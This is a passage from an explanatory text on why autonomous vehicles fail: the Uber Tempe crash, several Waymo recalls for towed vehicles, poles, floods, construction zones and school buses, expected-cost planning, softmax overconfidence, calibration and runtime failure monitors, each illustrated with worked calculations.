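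The lower threshold catches 0.9 more emergencies but causes 950 more false stops. It is worth using if missing an emergency is more than about 1,050 times as bad as a false stop. That may well be true when the emergency is a pedestrian and the false stop is only a jolt, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

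Requiring the low-threshold system to raise the alarm twice in a row reduces false stops but delays braking. If the errors in the two checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, cutting 1,000 false stops to 10, and the system would still catch 98% of the emergencies. In practice, both checks are of the same plastic bag, so their errors are not independent and the gain is smaller. The car also keeps moving during the wait, covering about 19 metres in a second at 43 mph. In Tempe, the wait used up five-sixths of the remaining time.

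Removing the wait would have achieved little under Uber's other limits. Deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s³, so the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. Starting with no braking, it would have lost about 8 mph in that time. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum, it would have lost about 16 mph. The system would have had to recognise the danger earlier, while the labels were still changing, to avoid the collision.

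After the one-second suppression, the car braked at 7 m/s² if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car slowed only gradually and sounded an alert, which worry about false alarms does not explain. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be technically reasonable, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

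Uber removed the suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

Prediction can also fail when the system has seen the object. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in the central turning lane of a road in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. Part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

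Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, states that the software may have incorrectly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) attributed this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the towed pickup.

Prediction software can usually assume that a vehicle will move roughly where its wheels point. The towed pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, but the tow truck controlled its movement. A predictor that treats the pickup as an independent vehicle may expect it to steer out of the lane. This is one plausible explanation, but the filing does not describe the path the software predicted. The filing lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported", so it does not show whether the predictor was learned or hand-written.

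The second collision is evidence that the first was not caused by a chance sensor error. Both cars were running the same software when they encountered the same unusual arrangement, and the second car could not use the first impact as a warning. Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December and had updated every affected vehicle by 12 January 2024.

### Poles, gates and chains

Waymo's next recall concerned an object that does not move at all. On 21 May 2024, one of its cars was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to be true together for such a collision:

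- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system had given it a "low damage score";
- it was in the car's intended path;
- there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which a car could use to drive over a paper cup but not a brick. If so, the system detected the pole but misjudged what kind of object it was. The last condition also suggests that cars may have avoided other poles only because of nearby objects, such as bins. In that case, many uneventful trips past poles would have hidden the fault.

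Waymo corrected both the software and the map, so that either could keep a car away from a pole if the other was wrong. The cause is again "NR".

On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), into 22 incidents involving Waymo cars, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) refers to 16 collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and December 2024, seven cited by NHTSA and nine more supplied by Waymo. None caused an injury. The recall covers 1,212 vehicles.

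The filing attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded". The first would be a perception fault. A chain, for example, is thin enough to return very few laser points. The second would be a planning fault, in which the car detects the barrier but does not treat it as something to stop for. The filing does not list how many of the 16 collisions involved each fault, and the cause is again "NR".

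NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and barrier recalls and its analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The agency had earlier said several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver should avoid. By the time the investigation closed, it had collected 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

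Waymo claims in its filing that the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting such barriers, but it did not end these collisions. In the month NHTSA closed its case, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward and touched it at about 2 mph, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Because the car initially stopped for the arm, a simple failure to detect it is unlikely.

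### A child behind a stopped vehicle

A self-driving system cannot label or track a pedestrian who is hidden behind a vehicle. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of vehicles near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of one of them and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone.

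Waymo claims in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also claims that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced the research behind such comparisons, including a method for estimating how quickly an attentive driver responds.

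The comparison covers only the last moments. Waymo's model starts the simulated human at the speed and position the automated car already had, then compares how the two respond. It does not test whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly along that street.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools and what the car did after the impact.

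Approach speed matters a great deal in such cases. A car can stop for somebody who appears at distance *d* only if

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*,

where *v* is its speed, *t* its response time and *a* its braking. With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car can travel at about 17 mph if a child might appear eight metres ahead, but only at about 12 mph if she might appear five metres ahead.

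Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. By Waymo's figures, its car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the Waymo car had just passed, would have stopped within the same braking distance, because 15² is only 225. Waymo's simulated human driver slowed from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of only 17² − 14² = 93, but if that driver had already slowed to 10 mph, the contact would have been at less than 3 mph. Slowing down in advance can therefore matter more than reacting quickly, although this rough calculation leaves out many details, including how the child would have moved, and does not show that attentive drivers do slow to 10 mph there.

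To slow down in advance, the software needs some way to represent a child it cannot see. Engineers can have it assume that a pedestrian may be at the edge of each blind spot, or write a rule for streets near schools. A learned planner may also learn to slow down from human drivers, if the recordings include enough morning driving near schools. Waymo did not say in its statement whether its system uses any of these methods. The NTSB released a preliminary account on 3 March 2026 and had not published a probable cause by September.

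## Hazards the system detects but does not treat as dangerous

A self-driving system can detect a hazard, label it correctly and still drive into it, because stopping also carries risks and the planner has to compare them with the risks of continuing. Waymo's recalls for flooded roads, freeway construction zones and school buses all involve this comparison, although in the construction-zone case the company left open whether the cars had recognised the hazard.

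### How a planner ranks manoeuvres

One common kind of planner generates several candidate manoeuvres, estimates what could go wrong with each, and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. For a manoeuvre *m*,

expected cost of *m* = Σⱼ P(*j* | *m*) × *C*ⱼ.

Here *j* runs over the possible bad outcomes, P(*j* | *m*) is the estimated probability of outcome *j* if the car carries out *m*, and *C*ⱼ is the penalty for that outcome. The units of the penalties are arbitrary because only the ratios between penalties affect the choice.

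Here is an invented example. A car on a fast road detects water across its lane. The software estimates a 0.2 probability that driving on will end in a loss of control, which has a penalty of 100. If the car stops in the lane, there is a 0.05 probability that the vehicle behind will hit it, with a penalty of 500. The expected costs are

- driving on: 0.2 × 100 = 20;
- stopping: 0.05 × 500 = 25.

The planner drives into the water because it calculates an expected penalty of 20 for driving on and 25 for stopping. If the estimated probability of losing control rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected penalty for driving on would rise to 30 and the car would stop. The choice changes at 0.25, so near that value a small error in judging the water can change what the car does. The car would also stop if the penalty for losing control were above 125, or if the estimated risk of being hit from behind were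 below 0.04.

Real planners also evaluate intermediate options such as slowing down. Suppose the probability of harm at full speed is 0.3, and slowing down is modelled as halving it but adding a small risk of being hit from behind.

| Manoeuvre (invented figures) | Cost of harm from the water | Cost of being hit from behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0 | 30 |
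| Slow down and continue | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 0.015 × 500 = 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.05 × 500 = 25 | 25 |

The planner chooses to slow down, which is right for a shallow puddle because the main danger there is skidding at speed. But deep or fast-moving water can carry away even a slow car. If slowing down leaves the probability of harm at 0.3, its true cost is 37.5, the highest of the three options, yet a planner that treats all water as a puddle would still choose it.

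The estimate also has to rise early enough. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, a car at 40 mph needs about 64 metres to stop at a gentle 2.5 m/s². If the estimate rises only when the water is 40 metres away, the car has to brake at 4 m/s², which gives the driver behind less time to react. Suppose this raises the probability of being hit from 0.05 to 0.08. Stopping then carries a penalty of 40, so it is better than driving on at full speed only if the probability of harm from the water is above 0.4.

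Engineers can take a hazard out of this trade-off. A hard constraint, like the limits *g* in the planning problem described earlier, rules out every manoeuvre that enters the water, however great the risk from behind. A strict ranking of rules has a similar effect, because the planner compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. A lower-ranked rule can therefore never outweigh a higher-ranked one.

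Both methods still depend on a threshold for deciding that the water is dangerous. The car stops for puddles if the threshold is very low, but if it is 0.5, a car that estimates the danger at 0.3 still drives on. A constraint can also leave the planner with no permitted manoeuvre, for example when there is deep water ahead and a lorry close behind.

Engineers may have to infer a learned planner's trade-off by changing the scene and observing what the planner chooses. In its filings on the three recalls, Waymo gives no penalties or probabilities and does not identify which parts of the software were learned. The calculations above therefore show how such a fault can arise, but they cannot reconstruct what happened in Waymo's cars.

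### Flooded roads

The flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles, essentially Waymo's whole fleet at the time. Waymo told NHTSA that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The middle row of the table shows the same choice.

Several faults could cause a vehicle to detect standing water and still drive into it. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. It may also have attached too small a penalty to entering deep water, or too large a penalty to stopping. The fact that the problem was restricted to higher-speed roads is some evidence that the penalty for stopping was too large, because stopping risks a collision from behind, which is worse on a fast road. A vehicle at 40 mph has about two and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. But higher speed also leaves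 less time to assess the water, so the restriction is also consistent with an error in judging depth.

The recall covers software from March 2022 up to the restrictions of 20 April 2026, so Waymo did not trace the behaviour to one bad update. The cars may have had the fault for years but rarely met the conditions that exposed it.

Floodwater swept away the empty Waymo car in San Antonio, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*. This was the second recent case in the city of a Waymo vehicle having trouble with flooding. Waymo suspended its San Antonio service, in what the same report called the company's longest shutdown. By mid-May the cars were driving there again, but without passengers.

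Elsewhere, Waymo relied on the weather and map limits introduced on the day of the flood. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* quotes the company as saying it was "refining our extreme weather operations during periods of intense rain". About a month after the limits took effect, online videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm.

Waymo responded by pausing service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, including Dallas, Houston and Austin. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reported the pauses on 22 May, citing the New York Times, and added that Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. The limits had not kept the Atlanta cars out of the water, though it is not clear whether those cars were on the faster roads that the recall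 covers.

The interim remedy works by predicting where floods will occur, so it fails when heavy rain falls on a street that the forecast or the map did not mark as risky. A car that enters such a street depends on the same driving software as before. As of the end of November 2026, no final remedy of the kind NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe appears to be public.

### Freeway construction zones

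NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the construction-zone recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles and two groups of events. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo says this happened because the cars "did not recognize" the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

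On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the cause was wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, describing the whole recall as a failure to recognise closures.

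A planner that compares the penalties for different paths can favour a closed lane. The closed lane often has no traffic, so the penalties for braking hard or coming close to another vehicle are low there, while cars in the open lane next to it are merging and slowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the open lane carries a penalty of 30 because of a likely conflict with a merging lorry, and that the only penalty for the closed lane is 20, for crossing a line of cones. The planner would move into the closed lane to avoid the lorry, even if it had detected every cone.

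If the software did not recognise the cones as a closure, the penalty would be close to zero and the car would make the same move. Engineers might be able to tell the two faults apart from the car's logs if the system records an explicit label for the construction zone. Seven events in one day suggest that the cars met a shared circumstance, as with the towed pickup truck, rather than seven unrelated sensor errors.

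Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software

- recognises freeway construction zones better;
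- gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards;
- reduces speed when the car detects that it may be in one.

This remedy addresses both of Waymo's explanations, so it does not show which was correct. Slowing down helps in either case, because it does not require the software to be certain about the zone. A lower speed reduces the harm from a wrong choice and gives the car more time to correct it. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones and made more remote assistance available. The company began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

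The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight events involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing all the freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

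On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company attributes the events behind the recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these events.

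The June software was meant to improve both the recognition of construction zones and the priority they receive, but less than five months later cars were driving into active zones again. These new events do not prove that the software failed in the situations it was designed for, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and the closures may have differed from those in May.

### The school bus and the courtesy feature

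Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street facing the right-hand side of a stopped bus. It stopped at first. Then, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away along its other side. On the way, it passed close to children getting off.

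The car's initial stop suggests that it had detected a reason to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, explains how a car in that position could start moving again. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature is sensible in ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi that blocks a bus can delay dozens of people. It had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour.

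The release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Waymo installed it widely in mid-September. From then on, a failure could develop in these steps:

1. The car detected a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stopped or began to stop.
2. While the car was giving way, the changed prediction software estimated what the bus and other vehicles intended to do.
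3. On that basis, the system determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The courtesy feature favoured moving, so as not to obstruct that vehicle.
5. The system gave this more weight than staying put, and the car drove on while the bus was still displaying its signals.

Waymo does not explain what the new prediction method got wrong. The method may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away, in which case a car near the front of the bus would be in the way. The Atlanta car had stopped in roughly that position. Waymo does not name the Atlanta event in the filing, but it dates the first known case of the fault to the same day. In that case the car slowed to 5 mph before proceeding, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring, so this may be the same event or a separate one.

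A hypothetical calculation shows how an update to one part can reverse a decision made in another. Suppose the penalty is 30 for passing the stopped bus and 100 for blocking a priority vehicle. If *b* is the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, the expected penalty for staying put is 100*b*. With the old predictor's estimate of *b* = 0.05, this was 5, so the car stayed. With the new predictor's estimate of *b* = 0.6, it is 60, so the car passes the bus, even though neither penalty setting has changed. The penalty of 30 was always too low for such a serious violation, but the old predictor never produced a value of *b* high enough for this to affect the decision.

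This makes it difficult to say which part was faulty. The prediction was wrong, at least in these encounters, and the courtesy feature responded to it as designed. The priority between courtesy and the stop arm was also wrong. It had been wrong before the update, but the situation in which it mattered had not arisen. Engineers who tested the new predictor by its average error might have found an improvement, because the average can improve despite a few new mistakes near school buses. A systematic analysis of how each part responds to another part's mistakes might have caught the problem before release.

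Road testing on an ordinary scale could easily miss the school bus fault. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, or about one for every 1.5 million miles. Citations undercount the events, and only a small part of that mileage was near school buses, but a test fleet driving 50,000 miles would probably have seen none. Because Waymo's fleet drove so much, NHTSA considered it very likely that the Atlanta event was not the first.

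Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and pointed out that the car's sensors and collision avoidance kept working while it passed a bus. That reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a car cannot brake for a child it cannot yet see, as the Santa Monica collision showed, and a bus blocks more of the view than an SUV. In one incident documented by Austin's school district, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

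Another recall, filed on the same day in November 2026 as the one for closed freeway lanes, also concerns a car that did not stay stopped. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The Straits Times reports that Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November. The software may have dropped the instruction to wait when the officer disappeared from view, whereas a human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. In both cases the software needs a rule for how long a reason to stop lasts and what evidence is enough to cancel it.

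### Restrictions, maps and new priorities

Waymo used different combinations of measures in the three recalls.

| Recall | Restricted operation | Maps and planned closures | Changes to driving decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Limits tied to weather; later, pauses in whole cities | Map changes to keep cars off risky roads | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Construction zones | Limits on freeway driving, lifted on 25 June 2026 | Better identification of planned zones | Higher priority for construction zones; lower speed when in doubt |
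| School buses | None; Waymo declined to suspend service | None reported | Staying stopped for the bus takes priority over making way |

Engineers can restrict a vehicle's operation before they understand the fault. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo could limit where its cars went without knowing why one had entered the water. A complete ban is also easy to verify, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. However, restrictions reduce service, and partial restrictions depend on knowing when and where the hazard will appear.

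Restricting service made more sense for school buses than for floods, because school buses run to a timetable. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports that Austin's school district had asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had fixed the problem of its cars illegally passing school buses. Stopping during those hours would have prevented most encounters with the buses, but Waymo would have lost much of the day's commuter traffic. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

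Map changes suit hazards with a known location, such as a road that floods often or a closure the highway authority has announced. The six Phoenix cars drove into zones scheduled in advance, so better information about planned closures could have helped them. Map changes are less useful when a crew moves its cones overnight or the police create a rolling roadblock.

Only a change of priorities alters what the car does once it faces the hazard. In the school-bus example, the remedy amounts to removing *b* from the decision, so the car stays where it is until the bus has switched off its signals, however likely it seems that the car is in the way. In the filing, Waymo describes the new priority but does not state whether it also corrected the prediction method. If it did not, the same wrong predictions could still affect other manoeuvres.

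A new priority can also create new faults. A car that always gives construction zones precedence over other freeway hazards might brake sharply for cones left on the shoulder, and a vehicle behind might hit it. Prioritising a hazard doesn't help if the perception system misses it, which may be why Waymo combined the new priority for construction zones with better recognition and lower speeds.

### School-bus incidents after the fix

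Waymo installed the school-bus update between 5 and 17 November 2025, outside its normal release schedule. It did not decide on a recall until 2 December, after its Safety Board reviewed information including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company claimed that the updates had raised its performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area".

By then there was already some evidence that the fix may have been incomplete. As of 5 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's had counted six. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* (2025), a communications specialist for the Austin district said that the twentieth citation came after Waymo claimed to have fixed the problem. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault described in its recall,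 so at least eight of the Austin cases had another cause, or Waymo had not linked them to the fault.

The NTSB is investigating two more incidents in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. A wrong answer from a human remote assistant also contributed to the first, so a new priority in the car's software could not have prevented every such error.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier evaluation. A recall query is an investigation into whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's document: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". NHTSA will examine whether the update was sufficient and what caused the later incidents.

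The query leaves open whether the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Knowing only that most came after the fix can mislead, because the periods before and after it differ so much in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Nearly a year then passed before the query opened, including about 36 weeks of school. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second. Sixty per cent would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.4. The fleet also grew in that time, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. If there were 60 incidents in the second period instead, most would again have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have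 risen to 1.7.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* reports that the company also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

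Seven months without a citation is limited evidence in Waymo's favour, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the event and then decide to penalise it. NHTSA counts reported incidents, whether or not they led to a citation. To judge the fix, the agency would need the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after the update, and the cause of each illegal pass. If undetected stop arms or bad remote advice caused the later passes, the new priority may have worked as intended.

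## Why the controller does not notice that it is failing

If the perception system misses a school bus's stop arm, nothing in the car registers the miss. A loose camera cable is much easier to detect because the images stop, and a simple timer can raise the alarm after a few missing frames. Similar timers catch many computing faults, but they can miss hardware errors that change a number without stopping the program.

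When low sun shines into a working camera, the camera keeps sending images of the right size at the right rate, but with a white patch where the road should be. The neural network processes the pixel values as usual and returns a path or a list of objects. It would do the same for an image of pure static, and a wrong answer has the same form as a right one. The system therefore needs an estimate of how reliable each answer is. The obvious candidate is the confidence score that many networks already produce.

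### How scores become confidence

A network that sorts objects into classes first computes a raw score *z* for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Engineers usually treat the largest *p* as the network's confidence. The table gives invented scores for a detector with three classes.

| Raw scores (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle) | Confidence in "pedestrian" |
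|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 87% |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% |
| −8, −9, −10 | 67% |

The first three rows could all come from the same image. If engineers doubled the numbers in the network's last layer, every score would double and the confidence would rise from 67% to 87%, even though the image had not changed. Training tends to increase the scores, because a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can reduce its loss further just by making the scores larger. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the network's confidence in the correct class, so the loss falls from 0.41 at 67% confidence to 0.14 at 87%.

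In the last row all the scores are low, which might mean that the object resembles none of the three classes. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the confidence is the same as in the first row. The network cannot output "none of these" unless engineers add a class for it, and even then it has to learn from examples what belongs in that class. Many planners return the coordinates of a path with no confidence score.

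### Confidence far from the training data

Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs would make a useful warning, but common networks do not reliably provide it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a striking version of this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. While the same units stay switched on, the whole network is a linear function of its input *x*:

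*z* = *Vx* + *a*.

The possible inputs fall into a finite number of regions, each with its own *V* and *a*. If an input *x* is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the scores are α*Vx* + *a*. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows in proportion to α, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical rows in *V*.

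A network with a single input, *x*, might score two classes as 0.5*x* and 0.3*x*. At *x* = 10, the scores differ by 2 and the network's confidence is 88%. At *x* = 50, they differ by 10 and its confidence is 99.995%. If the training data ended at *x* = 10, they provide no evidence about *x* = 50, yet the network's confidence is higher there.

The proof concerns inputs whose values can grow without limit, but a camera's pixels have a maximum value, so it does not show that a network will be confident about an image full of glare. For images, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that enforces low confidence far from the training data, and they found it effective in experiments. Engineers using such a method still have to choose which unfamiliar images to use in training, and glare on a wet road may look nothing like them.

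### Noise, missing knowledge and calibration

A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out or stay put, and no amount of training data would let the system predict which. This uncertainty comes from noise and is called aleatoric. Uncertainty can also come from lack of knowledge, as when a detector has had too few examples to learn from to recognise a person carrying a mattress. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. The car can plan for both of the pedestrian's possible actions, but when it lacks knowledge, its estimates of the possibilities may themselves be wrong. A softmax score of 50% does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, and a network that lacks knowledge may not give a low score.

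Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*,

so among 1,000 detections with 90% confidence, about 900 are correct. But this is an average over whatever conditions the test data contain. Suppose that 960 of the 1,000 detections come from clear weather, where 888 are correct, and 40 come from glare, where 12 are correct. The total is exactly 900, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but in glare its 90% confidence corresponds to an accuracy of 30%.

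A common repair is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, *T*. With *T* = 2, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 87% to 67%. Engineers choose *T* to fit a set of recorded examples, and the car uses that value in all weather. In the glare example, they would leave *T* at 1 because the overall figures already match.

### Monitors that look for signs of trouble

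Because confidence scores are unreliable, engineers add runtime monitors, components that watch the system while it drives and warn when its output may be wrong. One kind measures how far the current scene is from the training data (out-of-distribution detection). The engineers run the training images through the network and record the numbers *h* that one of its hidden layers produces. They calculate the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which describes how they normally vary together. On the road, the monitor computes

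*d*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

for each image and raises an alarm when *d* passes a threshold. If 99% of ordinary frames fall below the threshold and the camera delivers ten frames a second, the monitor still gives a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

An unusual scene is not necessarily dangerous. A carnival parade may differ greatly from the training data, but the car can drive past it safely if it keeps its distance. Conversely, PlanT 2.0 failed to steer round roadworks when the cones were missing, although the obstruction itself was familiar. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between detecting an unusual scene and predicting that the driving policy is about to fail.

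Another kind of monitor compares several models. Engineers train perhaps five networks on the same task with different random starting values, and the monitor measures how much their answers differ. This set of networks is called an ensemble. If two networks both give a 50% chance that an object is a pedestrian, the average is 50%. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests a lack of knowledge. Entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits, separates the two cases:

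*H*(average answer) = average *H* of the individual answers + disagreement.

For the two networks that both give 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it comes from the networks' own uncertainty. For the pair that disagree, the total is also 1 bit, but about 0.29 bits come from the networks' own uncertainty and 0.71 from their disagreement. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. They may also agree on the same wrong answer, especially if they learned from the same data.

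Consistency checks detect contradictions. If the radar measures a strong echo from something 40 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can also compare the newest plan with the one from half a second earlier, since a sound plan rarely changes abruptly unless the scene does. In Tempe, a monitor that counted changes in the pedestrian's label could have raised an alarm well over a second before the software declared an emergency, though the NTSB's report does not show how often labels also changed for harmless objects. Counting label changes would not detect a perception system that is steadily wrong.

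### Reading warnings from inside a driving model

A learned failure predictor is trained on examples of failure, so engineers do not have to define the warning signs in advance. They record a policy driving, mark the moments shortly before each failure, and train a second model to recognise those moments. Liang and colleagues built a predictor that takes the internal representations of an end-to-end driving model as input, and tested it on the research models DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD.

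Each of these models represents the scene as sets of vectors (lists of numbers) for other road users, for the car's own motion and plan, and for the map. The monitor leaves the driving model unchanged. It gives each vector *x* a risk score,

ℓ = *w* · *x* + *b*,

with separate values of *w* and *b* for the three sources. It then combines the scores of all *N* vectors into one:

*g* = log((1/*N*) Σ exp(ℓ)).

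This formula prevents the many harmless objects in a scene from masking a dangerous one. If 19 vectors score −4 and one scores 4, the plain average is −3.6, which converts to a risk of about 3%. The formula gives about 1.0, which converts to 73%.

Liang and colleagues ran the driving models on 220 routes in CARLA and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. They used 132 of the routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. They trained the monitor to flag any moment in the two seconds before a failure. The monitor is very small for a neural network, with at most 2,300 adjustable numbers, and takes less than 3% of the driving model's running time.

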